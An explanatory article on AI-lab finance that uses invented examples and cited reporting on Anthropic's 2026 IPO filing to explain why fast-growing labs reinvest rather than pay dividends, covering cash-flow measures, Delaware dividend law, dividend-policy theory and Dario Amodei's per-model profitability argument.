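# Why fast-growing AI companies reinvest their money instead of paying it to investors

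## Revenue, profit, cash and the ways investors are paid

AI labs are companies that build large AI models and charge customers to use them. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both collect billions of dollars a year from customers and have raised even more from investors. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026) reported that the company has no plans in the near term to pay dividends, which are cash payments to shareholders of so much per share.

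Much of a lab's money goes on computing capacity, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres that the lab owns or rents. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) identifies compute as Anthropic's largest expense. A lab needs compute to build a model, which is called training, and to run the finished model when users send requests, which is called inference. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of inference grows with use.

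### From revenue to cash

A company spends most of its revenue on suppliers and staff, and it can pay its owners only from the cash that remains. Several accounting measures lie between revenue and that remaining cash. The example below uses an invented lab to show how they connect, and its figures could be in millions or billions of dollars.

*Revenue* is what a company charges its customers in a period, before anyone subtracts a cost. The lab's revenue for the year is 100.

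*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The lab spends 50 on serving them, nearly all of it for inference, so its gross margin is 50%. *How to think about AI company finances* (Lee, 2026) compares Amazon, which had a gross margin of 21% in 2001, with MoviePass, which sold cinema subscriptions for less than the tickets cost. In the first half of 2018, MoviePass charged its subscribers $121 million and paid $313 million for their tickets, a gross margin of minus 159%. Because its gross margin was positive, Amazon could hope to grow into a profit, whereas each additional typical customer increased MoviePass's loss.

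*Operating profit* is revenue minus all running costs, including research, before interest, tax and revaluations. The lab spends 15 on staff and sales and 45 on research compute, which covers training new models and the experiments that precede it. Total running costs come to 110, so the lab has an operating loss of 10. Research sits below the gross margin line because nobody can tie it to a particular sale; SEC's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), a brochure from the US regulator of share markets, draws the line in the same place. A lab can therefore earn a good margin on every request it serves and still make an operating loss. (Net profit, the "bottom line", is what remains after interest, tax and revaluations too. The invented lab has none of these.)

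*Operating cash flow* is the cash a business's operations bring in or use up. It differs from operating profit mainly because of timing. During the year, customers pay the lab 20 in advance for service it will provide next year. The lab has the cash, but accountants record it as a liability rather than revenue because the lab still owes the service. Adding the 20 to the operating loss of 10 gives an operating cash flow of +10. Next year the lab will count the 20 as revenue but receive no cash for it, while still paying for the inference. Unless customers prepay again, operating cash flow will then be 20 lower than operating profit.

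*Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus the cash a company spends on equipment and other long-lived assets. On the last day of the year the lab buys servers for 30, which takes free cash flow to -20. The purchase does not reduce this year's operating profit, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. If the servers last three years, the lab will record a cost of 10, called depreciation, in each of those years, although it will pay no more cash for them. If the lab had rented the same machines, the rent would have counted directly as a running cost. Two labs with identical computing capacity can therefore report quite different operating profits and free cash flows in a given year.

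Finally the lab sells new shares to investors for 60. Its cash rises by 40 over the year.

| Step | Amount | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | |
| Serving costs | -50 | Gross margin of 50% |
| Staff and sales | -15 | |
| Research compute | -45 | Operating profit of -10 |
| Prepayments from customers | +20 | Operating cash flow of +10 |
| Servers | -30 | Free cash flow of -20 |
| Sale of new shares | +60 | Change in cash of +40 |

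The last column describes one company in one year. A reporter could truthfully write that this lab lost 10, that its operations generated 10 in cash, that it burned through 20, or that it ended the year with 40 more in cash.

Coverage of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, has varied in this way. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report in The Register that led with a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment that used no cash and was tied to the company's rising valuation. The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million, while free cash flow, by Tully's calculation, was positive, at about $3.45 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, gave most weight to the company's first quarterly operating profit and its large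 cash reserves. Third-quarter figures followed within a week, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the new operating loss in the headline. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) paired revenue with the net loss. These accounts are compatible, but a reader comparing them has to check which measure and which months each one uses.

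### The cash identity

*Payout* means cash that a company gives its shareholders, either as dividends or by buying back their shares. One piece of arithmetic connects it to everything above:

free cash flow + new financing = payouts + change in cash

New financing is the cash a company raises by selling new shares or borrowing, minus any loans it repays. "Cash" here includes short-term investments that the company could quickly sell. For the invented lab, the two sides of the equation are -20 + 60 and 0 + 40, which both equal 40.

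The equation holds for every company in every year. If payouts exceed free cash flow, the company must raise new money or run down its cash. If the lab had paid a dividend of 15, its cash would have risen by 25, and the 15 would in effect have come from the people who had just bought the new shares. A large bank balance doesn't prove that the money came from customers. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, so almost all of that cash could have come from investors.

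Positive free cash flow is not automatically available to shareholders either. The measure has no official formula, but the law firm Haynes Boone gives the usual one as operating cash flow less capital expenditure. It adds that the SEC does not think the name makes the calculation clear. In guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *Presentation of Free Cash Flow*, SEC staff also warn companies against presenting free cash flow as money they can spend freely, because many have loans to service or other compulsory payments that the measure leaves out. For an AI lab, the obvious example is a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years, often whether or not the lab uses it. A lab with free cash flow of 10 this year might owe 50 under such a contract next spring.

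### The legal test for a dividend

A company that has the cash to pay its investors must also follow company law, which varies by state in the United States. Delaware's law matters most because about two-thirds of publicly traded American companies have their legal home there, according to OpenCasebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

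The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* and the sections that follow it contain the test. Directors may pay a dividend out of the company's *surplus*. If there is no surplus, they may pay it out of net profits from the current financial year, the previous one, or both. Surplus has a precise meaning here:

surplus = total assets - total liabilities - stated capital

Stated capital is the part of shareholders' money that the company formally sets aside as capital. Shares commonly have a "par value", a nominal amount that may be a small fraction of a cent. If all of a company's shares have one, the board only has to count their total par value as capital, so stated capital can be tiny. Everything investors paid above par can then go towards surplus.

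Suppose the invented lab began the year with no assets and no debts. It ends the year with 40 in cash and 30 in servers, and it owes customers 20 of service, so its net assets are 50. If the par value of all its shares adds up to 1, its surplus is 49. Under the surplus test alone, the board could pay out all 40 of its cash, even after a year with an operating loss and negative free cash flow. Doing so would be reckless, since the lab would have no cash left to provide the service customers have already bought, and rules that protect creditors might well forbid it. But the operating loss does not itself make the dividend unlawful. A dividend is therefore not evidence that a company has earned anything, because shareholders may simply be getting their own money back.

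The alternative test, based on recent profits, helps a company in the opposite position, one that makes a profit this year but has no surplus because past losses used up all the capital it raised. Its directors may distribute that profit, with one exception. Preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually hold, can give their owners priority when a company hands out its assets. If losses have cut the company's capital below the amount those shares represent, the directors must wait until the company has made up the shortfall.

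Buybacks face a similar limit. A company generally may not buy its own shares if its capital is impaired or if the purchase would impair it, so in practice it must have surplus, although the statute allows some exceptions, including for preferred shares. Delaware's courts look to the present value of assets and liabilities rather than the balance sheet figures, so a board can commission a valuation before it pays. Directors who wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful dividend or buyback are personally liable for six years for the full amount, with interest. They have a defence if they relied in good faith on the company's records or on suitable experts. Directors & Boards' *Revaluing Assets and Liabilities When Paying Dividends or Repurchasing Shares* describes the worry behind these rules, that a large payout may leave a company with too much debt and too little to pay its creditors.

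A company that passes the test still doesn't have to pay a dividend. Shareholders have no general right to one, according to OpenCasebook's *DGCL Sec. 170*, and the directors decide whether to pay it. Investors can still negotiate dividend terms in advance. The terms of preferred shares may promise their holders a dividend. Morris Nichols, a Delaware law firm, notes that these terms may also forbid dividends on common shares or require the preferred holders' consent.

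### Two meanings of "reinvest"

People say a growing company "reinvests its profits" to describe two very different situations, though shareholders receive no cash in either.

Sometimes the company has spare cash and keeps it. Suppose the invented lab had spent 15 on research compute instead of 45, and nothing else in its operations had changed. It would have had an operating profit of 20, operating cash flow of 40 and, after buying the servers, free cash flow of 10. Its board could have paid out the 10 without selling new shares, or kept it in the company. Keeping it is *retention*, and "reinvest" fits once the company puts the money to work. According to the SEC's brochure for beginners, companies almost never distribute everything they earn.

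Sometimes, though, the company has nothing to keep, because its spending on growth exceeds its income. Lee illustrates this with a coffee chain. Each shop pays $6,000 a month in rent, buys beans at $2 a cup and sells coffee at $4. A new shop loses $5,500 in its first month, but its sales grow and it breaks even after about a year. The owner then opens two more shops. The first shop now earns $500 a month and the new ones lose $5,500 each, so the chain loses $10,500. A year later the owner opens four more, and the monthly loss reaches $14,500, even though every shop more than a year old makes money. Investors cover these losses. If the owner stopped opening shops and the existing ones kept growing as before, the chain would become profitable.

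The original invented lab is in the coffee chain's position, with free cash flow of -20. OpenAI was in the same position in 2025, on a vastly larger scale. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported accounts that put its revenue that year at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Such companies don't generate cash to pay out, so the useful question is whether investors should keep supplying money. The answer depends on how much of the spending is for growth. A coffee chain can stop opening shops and keep the ones it has, but a lab that stopped training new models might lose customers to a rival with a better one. In that case, part of the 45 the invented lab spends on research compute is closer to upkeep.

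### How cash reaches investors

An investor in a company can receive cash by four main routes:

- **Dividend:** the company pays every holder of a class of shares the same amount per share, and they keep their shares.
- **Buyback:** the company buys shares from holders who want to sell, which leaves the remaining holders with a larger fraction of the company.
- **Sale of shares:** the investor sells to someone else, such as another fund, a company making a takeover or a member of the public on a stock exchange.
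- **Contractual share of revenue:** the company agrees to pay an investor or business partner a percentage of its revenue, which it may owe even in a year when it makes a loss.

Only dividends and buybacks count as payouts in the cash identity. When one investor sells existing shares to another, the cash comes from the buyer and the company's cash balance does not change. The November prospectus for Anthropic's public offering covered 801,351,354 new shares, whose proceeds would go to the company, and 23,648,646 existing shares, whose proceeds would go to the holders selling them. A revenue share does take cash out of the company, but under a contract, so the recipient need not own shares or wait for the board to declare a dividend.

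## When keeping money in the company beats paying it out

A company that retains cash asks its shareholders to go without money now in the hope that their shares will gain more than they gave up. The usual case for doing so runs like this:

1. The company has projects that will return more than its cost of capital, which is the yearly return investors could expect elsewhere at the same risk.
2. Shareholders who received the cash could not earn as much themselves without taking more risk.
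3. Money from outside the company costs more than money it already has, or takes longer to arrive.
4. So the company should keep the cash and invest it.

A company with good projects has a reason to invest, but it could pay out all its cash and sell new shares to fund them. Keeping the cash is the better plan only when outside money would cost more or take longer to raise.

### The net present value rule

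The net present value (NPV) of a project is the value today of its future cash, discounted at the cost of capital, minus what the project costs. If investors can earn 10% elsewhere, $110m due in a year is worth $100m now, because $100m invested today would grow to $110m. The rule is to take projects with a positive NPV and reject those with a negative one.

If a firm with a 10% cost of capital earns $100m in cash every year forever, starting a year from now, and pays it all out, it is worth $100m / 0.10 = $1,000m, since $1,000m invested at 10% would also produce $100m a year without shrinking.

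Now suppose the firm keeps the first year's $100m and puts it into a project that returns 20% a year forever. Shareholders receive nothing in year one and $120m a year from then on. At the end of year one those payments are worth $1,200m, which is $1,200m / 1.1, or about $1,091m, today. The firm's value has risen by about $91m. The result depends entirely on the project's return:

| Return on the project | Yearly payout from year two | Value today | Change |
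|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $120m | $1,091m | +$91m |
| 10% | $110m | $1,000m | none |
| 5% | $105m | $955m | -$45m |

The 5% project would leave shareholders poorer, even though the firm's accounts would show a profit on it every year. The $100m it uses could have earned them $10m a year elsewhere, but the project would earn only $5m.

Warren Buffett, the investor who ran the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, proposed a similar test in his 1984 letter to shareholders. As Hopkins (2024) summarises it in *Warren Buffett*, a company should retain earnings only if they have a reasonable prospect of creating at least as much market value for shareholders as the amount retained. At the end of year one, the $100m in the example creates $200m of market value at a 20% return, $100m at 10% and $50m at 5%. A general boom in share prices can make poor investments seem to pass Buffett's test, which makes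 it harder to apply to a company's record.

### The growth formula

Most growing companies retain some of their earnings every year, so one project is too simple a model. If the share retained and the return on new investment never change, the value of the company is

P = E(1 - b) / (r - bR)

where P is the value today, E is next year's earnings, b is the share of earnings retained, r is the cost of capital and R is the return on new investment. The top of the fraction is next year's payout. On the bottom, bR is the rate at which earnings grow. A company that retains 40% of its earnings and invests them at 20% adds 8% to its earnings each year, and its payouts grow at the same pace. The formula is the sum of all those payouts, each discounted at r.

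With E at $100m, b at 0.4 and r at 10%, the results are:

| Return on new investment | Growth of earnings | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | $60m / 0.02 = $3,000m |
| 10% | 4% | $60m / 0.06 = $1,000m |
| 5% | 2% | $60m / 0.08 = $750m |

A firm that retained nothing would be worth $1,000m. Compared with that, growth adds $2,000m to the value of one company, adds nothing to the value of another and lowers the value of a third by $250m, even though the third company's earnings rise every year. Growth alone is therefore not evidence that retaining earnings makes a company more valuable.

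Someone who buys at these prices earns 10% a year in every case. For the $3,000m company, this is a 2% payout plus 8% growth, and for the $750m company it is an 8% payout plus 2% growth. The gain from unusually good projects goes to whoever owned the shares before the price reflected how good the projects were. Later buyers can pay so much for an excellent company that they earn only an ordinary return.

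The formula stops working when bR reaches r. If the first company retained 50% instead of 40%, its payouts would grow at 10% a year. Discounting at 10% would exactly cancel that growth, so every future year would add the same amount to today's value and the total would have no limit. At 60% the formula gives minus $2,000m, which is meaningless. The results become unreliable well before retention reaches 50%. Retaining 45% gives $5,500m and 49% gives $25,500m, so small changes to a guess about the distant future outweigh everything else in the valuation.

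No real company can invest ever larger sums at 20% forever, so it makes more sense to assume that a fast-growing company's growth will slow. Suppose the firm retains all its earnings for ten years at a 20% return, then stops growing and pays everything out. Its earnings reach about $619m in year eleven. The payouts from then on are worth about $2,387m today, more than twice the value of paying out $100m a year from the start. If the return were 5% instead, the firm would be worth only about $628m. In both cases, all the value comes from payouts that shareholders wait more than ten years to receive.

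### The return on the next dollar

The decision to keep money in the company depends on the *marginal* return, which is what the next dollar will earn. Companies usually defend keeping it by pointing instead to their *average* return on all the money they have ever invested.

Suppose a firm has invested $400m and earns $100m a year on it, an average return of 25%. It has another $100m to invest, and its managers take the best opportunities first:

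| Next investment | Return | Added yearly earnings | NPV at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $40m | 30% | $12m | +$80m |
| Next $30m | 12% | $3.6m | +$6m |
| Last $30m | 4% | $1.2m | -$18m |

If the firm invests the whole $100m, the new money earns 16.8% on average and the company as a whole earns 23.4%. Both figures are far above the cost of capital, so you can't tell from them that the last $30m loses value. Shareholders do best if the firm invests $70m and pays out $30m, which leaves them $18m better off than if it invests everything.

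As a company grows, each additional dollar it reinvests tends to earn less, because the company uses up its best opportunities and small ones no longer make much difference to it. In *Warren Buffett's 1984 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett warned Berkshire investors about this: "Our historical 22% rate is just that - history." Earning even 15% a year over the next decade would take about $3.9 billion in total profits. Buffett wrote that this would require a few big ideas and admitted he had none at the time.

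The average can also mislead in the other direction. The expanding coffee chain in Lee's example lost money overall, yet each new shop could have been a good investment. Similarly, neither an AI lab's operating loss nor a healthy margin on its current models shows whether its next model will be a good investment. To justify keeping its money, the lab needs a forecast of what the next round of spending will return.

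### What shareholders could earn elsewhere

The cost of capital already accounts for what shareholders could earn elsewhere, so the premise that they could not do as well themselves amounts to assuming that the company uses the right rate. That rate is hard to determine. Modigliani and Miller (1958) began *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* by asking what a firm's cost of capital is when nobody knows what its assets will yield. Investors can look up the interest on a government bond, but they have to estimate the return that a risky project should offer.

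The value of a new project depends on its own risk, not the risk of the company's existing business. Suppose a company spends $100m on a project that returns $20m a year forever. If investments of similar risk return 10% a year, the project is worth $200m. If they return 25%, it is worth only $80m. A company with a safe existing business can easily overvalue a speculative venture by judging it against the low return its shareholders accept on the safe business.

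The project's return also has to be an average across all outcomes, including failure. If a venture has an equal chance of returning 40% a year or 0%, its expected return is 20%, and managers who quote 40% are leaving out the chance of failure.

Shareholders also differ in when they want their money; a retired shareholder may want cash this year, while a younger one may prefer growth. *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance* (DeAngelo and Karpoff, 2026) sets out the standard answer, known as Fisher separation after the economist Irving Fisher. If everyone can trade shares at a fair price, everyone gains from a decision that makes the company more valuable, because those who want cash can sell some shares. The principle fails if shareholders cannot get a fair price. An employee of a private company who cannot easily sell their shares in it could reasonably prefer a dividend to more valuable shares.

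### Why payouts can be irrelevant

In 1961 Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani showed that, under certain conditions, paying a dividend doesn't change a company's value. The firm in the first example shows why. It ends year one with $100m in cash, the chance to invest $100m at 20% forever, and 110 million shares.

If the firm keeps the cash and invests it, it is worth $1,200m, or about $10.91 a share. If it pays the $100m out as a dividend, it has to sell $100m of new shares to fund the project. The business is the same, so it is still worth $1,200m. The new investors will insist on $100m worth of shares, which means 10 million shares at $10 each. The original shareholders have $100m in cash and shares worth $1,100m.

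| Plan | Cash to original shareholders | Value of their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cash and invest it | $0 | $1,200m | $1,200m |
| Pay it out, sell new shares and invest | $100m | $1,100m | $1,200m |
| Pay it out and skip the project | $100m | $1,000m | $1,100m |

The dividend makes no difference, while the project adds $100m. Someone who owns 1% of the firm and wants $1m in cash can get it under either of the first two plans. If the firm pays a dividend, the owner receives $1m and keeps shares worth $11m. If it doesn't, the owner can sell $1m of a $12m holding and still have $11m left. Economists call such a sale a homemade dividend.

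Douglas Diamond, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, explains the logic in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (2015). If a company's profits and investments are fixed, it has to raise the money for a bigger dividend another way, such as by selling shares. The theorem's strict conditions, as DeAngelo and Karpoff list them, are fixed investment, no taxes, no trading costs, investors and companies too small to influence prices, and share prices that already reflect all information, including what only managers know.

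Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the first half of 2026 and sold new shares that November. It could have paid a dividend and sold slightly more shares to cover it. Under the theorem's conditions, this would have left its existing owners neither richer nor poorer, so the case against such a dividend has to rest on the conditions that do not hold in practice.

### The dispute over the theorem

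The example leaves out the option of keeping cash without investing it in a project, which companies often do. DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*, argue that the theorem depends on this omission. Miller and Modigliani's assumptions force a company to distribute all its free cash flow every year. Because every permitted policy pays out the full amount, they all give shareholders the same value.

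Suppose the firm earning $100m a year pays out $60m each year and locks the other $40m in a vault forever. Its business and projects are unchanged, but its shares are worth $600m instead of $1,000m. Homemade dividends do not help because, as DeAngelo and Karpoff point out, investors cannot sell their shares for value the company will never distribute, so all the shareholders together could raise at most $600m. DeAngelo and DeAngelo conclude that companies need a rule for payouts as well as the NPV rule for investments. They call this rule "full payout" in *Payout Policy Pedagogy* (2007), meaning that over time the company should distribute everything its investments generate. The timing can vary as long as any money the company keeps earns a fair return in the meantime.

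Diamond thinks this simply restates the original theorem. He believes Miller and Modigliani would have agreed that idle cash changes a company's value, because they would have counted holding it as an investment decision. Handley (2008), in *Dividend policy*, tries to reconcile the two sides by giving a central role to share buybacks and to the costs that arise when managers' interests differ from owners'.

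Magni (2009), in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, offers the clearest way through. Call the payout in each year minus that year's free cash flow h. It is negative when the company retains cash and positive when it pays out more than it generates. Payout policy makes no difference to value exactly when

h₁/(1 + r) + h₂/(1 + r)² + ... = 0

If the firm holds back $100m in year one and the cost of capital is 10%, it has to pay an extra $110m in year two to satisfy the equation. If it earns only 5% on the money and pays an extra $105m, shareholders lose $5m in year two, or about $4m in today's money. The equation also covers a company that pays an extra $100m this year by selling shares and owes the new investors $110m next year. It holds when the extra money, retained or raised, earns exactly its cost, and losses on one use of the money can cancel gains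 on another.

Aivazian and Callen (2023), in *Some Fallacies in Corporate Finance*, reject the claim that dividends matter in a market without frictions. They argue that if bargaining cost nothing, somebody would buy the firm with the vault, perhaps for $700m, and distribute the full $1,000m. DeAngelo and Karpoff reply that this explains why a bad policy would not last but does not show that all policies are equally good.

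Much of this disagreement is over whether to call holding idle cash a payout decision or an investment decision. Either way, the cash has to earn a fair return for its risk and eventually reach shareholders. Government bonds are less risky than a new business, so a fair return on them is lower. A company therefore does not destroy value just because its cash earns less than its projects.

### Why outside money costs more

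Tax is the simplest reason to avoid paying money out and raising it again. If shareholders pay 20% tax on dividends, a firm that pays them $100m and then raises the same amount from them has left them $20m poorer without changing its business. The loss varies by shareholder, and a pension fund that pays no tax on dividends loses nothing. Diamond describes a 1978 paper in which Miller and Myron Scholes argued that taxable investors could also offset the tax by holding assets in tax-sheltered entities and using tax-deductible borrowing.

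Tax is a weaker argument for simply delaying a dividend. At a 20% tax rate, a $100m dividend paid today leaves investors $80m, which grows to $88m in a year at 10%. If the firm keeps the $100m and earns 10%, it can pay out $110m next year, which also leaves $88m after tax. Ignoring tax on the investment returns, delay gains nothing unless the dividend tax rate changes. This reasoning is part of the "new view" of dividend taxes. In *Dividends and Taxes*, Gordon and Dietz compare the new view with two other explanations of why firms pay taxable dividends at all. Their evidence best fits the explanation that dividends limit the damage from conflicts between managers and owners.

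Selling new shares also involves fees, paperwork and delay. If a bank charges 5% of what it raises, a firm that needs $100m has to sell about $105m of shares. If the firm needs that $100m for a project whose future cash is worth $103m today, it gains $3m if it already has the money but loses about $2m if it has to sell shares. Whether a project with a small margin is worth doing can therefore depend on where the money comes from.

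When a company raises money, investors' suspicion can cost it far more than the fees. *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) illustrates this with a company that has no cash and needs 100 for a project. The company is equally likely to be in a good situation or a bad one. In the good one, its existing business is worth 150 and the project has a net present value (NPV) of 20. In the bad one, the business is worth 50 and the project's NPV is 10. The managers know which situation is real, but investors don't.

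Suppose investors expect the company to sell shares in both situations. They value the existing shares at 115, the average of 170 and 60, and receive 100/215 of the company, or about 47%, for their 100. In the good situation, the company with its new project is worth 270, of which the original shareholders own about 144. They would have had 150 if the company had done nothing, so managers who act for them will refuse to sell shares, even though the project is a good one.

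Investors can work out that only a company in the bad situation would sell shares, so they value its existing shares at 60. In the bad situation, the company sells shares and invests, but in the good one it passes up the better project. On average the original shareholders have (150 + 60)/2 = 105, when they could have had 115 if the company had invested in both situations. It would have done so if it had started with 100 in the bank, so in this example having the cash in advance is worth an extra 10.

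The result depends on how good the project is. When Myers and Majluf raise the NPV in the good situation from 20 to 100, the company sells shares in both situations, because the project is too valuable to miss. The result also depends on managers acting for existing shareholders who keep their shares whatever happens. If these shareholders instead adjust their holdings in response to the company's decisions, having cash no longer affects which projects it takes. Myers and Majluf admit they have no compelling theoretical reason to prefer either assumption. They choose theirs because it fits the evidence. Studies from the early 1980s found that share prices fell on average when companies announced new shares, while one of them found no significant fall for new debt.

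They advise companies to use retained cash first, then safe debt, and to sell shares last. They also advise against paying a dividend if the company will have to sell shares to replace the money.

Large companies often pay investors and raise money in the same year. *Financing Payouts* (Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz, 2024) found that 43% of firms that made payouts also raised capital that year, and that outside money financed 31% of all payouts. Most of that money was debt, which Myers and Majluf regard as the cheaper kind of outside money, so the finding is easier to reconcile with the view that outside money is expensive. The paper links debt-financed payouts to profitable firms with moderate growth. A company that still makes losses usually cannot borrow on such easy terms.

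Starting a dividend can also limit what a company does later. Brav et al. (2005) surveyed 384 financial executives and found that they treated maintaining the dividend as about as important as investment, but bought back shares with the cash left after investing. An executive who expects to keep paying a dividend every year has good reason not to start one while the company's cash needs are still unpredictable.

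Anthropic had little trouble raising outside money in November 2026. Investors who expect very large returns buy shares despite knowing less than the managers, as in Myers and Majluf's second example. The premise that outside money is hard to get is therefore fairly weak for a lab in a boom, but it becomes stronger if the boom might end before the lab has raised what it needs.

### Cash for later

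Sometimes a company does best to hold its cash and invest later. Suppose it can spend $100m on a project that will earn $18m a year forever if demand is strong or $6m if demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. At a 10% cost of capital, the average earnings of $12m a year are worth $120m today, so investing now has a net present value of $20m.

If the firm waits a year, it will know whether demand is strong and can invest only if it is, for an NPV of $80m at that point. With a 50% chance of strong demand and the same 10% discount rate, waiting is worth about $36m today, which is $16m more than the $20m NPV of investing now. The NPV rule still works if the firm treats "invest next year" as a competing project, but a company that approves every project with a positive NPV as soon as it appears will often invest too early.

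The value of waiting is a reason to hold cash only if raising money later would be slow or expensive. If the firm could raise $100m instantly and at no cost next year, it could pay out its cash now and lose nothing. Suppose instead that raising money takes months and there is a one-in-four chance that a rival will take the opportunity first. Demand is strong half the time, so the firm has a one-in-eight chance of losing $80m. Having the cash ready is then worth about $9m today. Holding more than the firm could plausibly need adds no benefit and gives managers more money to misuse.

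Keeping cash can also preserve a firm's chance to expand. A small trial might have an NPV of minus $2m on its own but a 50% chance of leading, a year later, to a $100m project with an NPV of $30m. Including that chance, the trial is worth about $12m. If the firm won't be able to pay for the larger project, the trial is worth minus $2m.

Myers and Majluf say a company can also prepare by selling shares before it needs the money, while managers know little that investors don't. This could be a sensible reason to raise more than the company plans to spend soon, but it is less useful if managers always know more than the market. In that case, they recommend building up cash by retaining it.

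Commitments to buy compute reduce the value of waiting, because a lab that signs one has already made part of its investment decision. A lab whose commitments are as large as its cash balance has much less freedom to wait than a lab with the same balance and no commitments.

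## How each AI model can earn a profit while the company loses cash

An AI lab spends most of each additional dollar it invests on a new model. These investments can be profitable even while the lab loses more cash every year, because it pays for each model before selling it and each model costs far more than the last.

### Costs that grow with use and costs that do not

Economists would call research and training a fixed cost, which a lab pays before the first customer uses the model, and inference a variable cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion, enough to pay for inference but not for research compute as well.

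Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and each user pays $150 a year and costs $50 a year to serve. The result after one year depends on how many users share the training cost:

| Users | Training cost per user | Serving cost per user | Total cost per user | Profit on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $200 | $50 | $250 | -$500m |
| 10 million | $100 | $50 | $150 | none |
| 20 million | $50 | $50 | $100 | +$1,000m |
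| 100 million | $10 | $50 | $60 | +$9,000m |

Above 10 million users, each extra user adds $100 of profit. A lab with 20 million users could cut its price to $100 and still break even, while a rival with 10 million would lose $500m at that price. This gives labs a reason to spend heavily on winning customers early. But the average cost per user can never fall below the $50 it takes to serve each one, and users who pay nothing still add to the lab's costs.

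Anthropic's compute costs have fallen relative to its revenue, as the table predicts. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the company's prospectus, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over the last year of that period, revenue grew by 1,368% and compute costs by 300%. Spreading training costs over more customers probably explains part of the improvement. Cheaper inference may also have contributed, as may a shortage of compute, since a lab that runs short can serve its customers by taking capacity from research.

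Labs also contract for compute in advance, so within a year, even the cost of inference is partly fixed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A lab commits to $100 billion of compute for the year. It uses half for inference, which supports $150 billion of revenue, and half for training, for a profit of $50 billion. But the lab has to choose the total before it knows how much customers will buy. If they buy half as much as it expected, its revenue is $75 billion, its compute still costs $100 billion, and it loses $25 billion. It can use the spare capacity for research, so it may train a stronger model in the year it loses money. Amodei concludes that a lab's profit or loss in a given year depends largely on whether it underestimated or overestimated demand.

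### Each model as a separate business

Amodei had set out a simpler argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab trains a successor for $1 billion. In 2025 the successor brings in $2 billion, and the lab spends $10 billion on a third model.

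| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Cash for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100m | -$100m |
| 2024 | $200m | $1,000m | -$800m |
| 2025 | $2,000m | $10,000m | -$8,000m |

Each of the first two models brought in twice what the lab spent on it, yet the company's yearly loss grew 80-fold. Amodei says this is because the lab is in effect founding a new and much more expensive company every year while it collects the income from the previous one. Lee's coffee chain also loses more money as it expands, but its new shops all cost the same, while each of the lab's new models costs ten times as much as the last.

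The example, which Amodei called cartoonish, ignores the cost of inference. The sums work only if the $200m is what remains after the lab pays to serve its customers. He included that cost in the later interview. A model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion in inference, so it makes $2 billion over its life. In that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company loses $7 billion.

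The argument depends on revenue keeping pace with training costs, and Amodei offered a reason to expect this. Suppose spending ten times as much takes a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student. He said that pharmaceutical companies, if asked, would often say the better model is worth about ten times as much to them. He did not give figures for any real model. When Collison suggested that models might earn back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make a specific claim, saying only that the business looks very viable when considered model by model.

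### The condition for losing cash

The argument can be written as a formula. Let T be what the lab spent on training last year. Each dollar of it brings back m dollars this year, after the cost of inference. This year's training spending is g times last year's. Then

cash this year = mT - gT = (m - g)T

In Amodei's first example, each model returns twice what it cost to train (m = 2) and the next model costs ten times as much to train (g = 10), so each year the lab loses eight times what it spent on training the year before. In his second example, m is 3 and g is still 10, so the lab loses seven times the previous year's training spending.

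Whether a model is a good investment depends only on m. A model earns back its cost if m is greater than 1. Because the money arrives a year later, the model has a positive net present value only if m is greater than 1 + r, or 1.1 at a 10% cost of capital. The company's cash flow also depends on g, and the lab loses cash whenever g is greater than m, even if each model earns a profit.

| m | g | Result for each model | Company's cash for the year |
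|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Doubles its money | -8T |
| 2 | 2 | Doubles its money | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | Doubles its money | +0.5T |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | Loses half its money | +0.1T |

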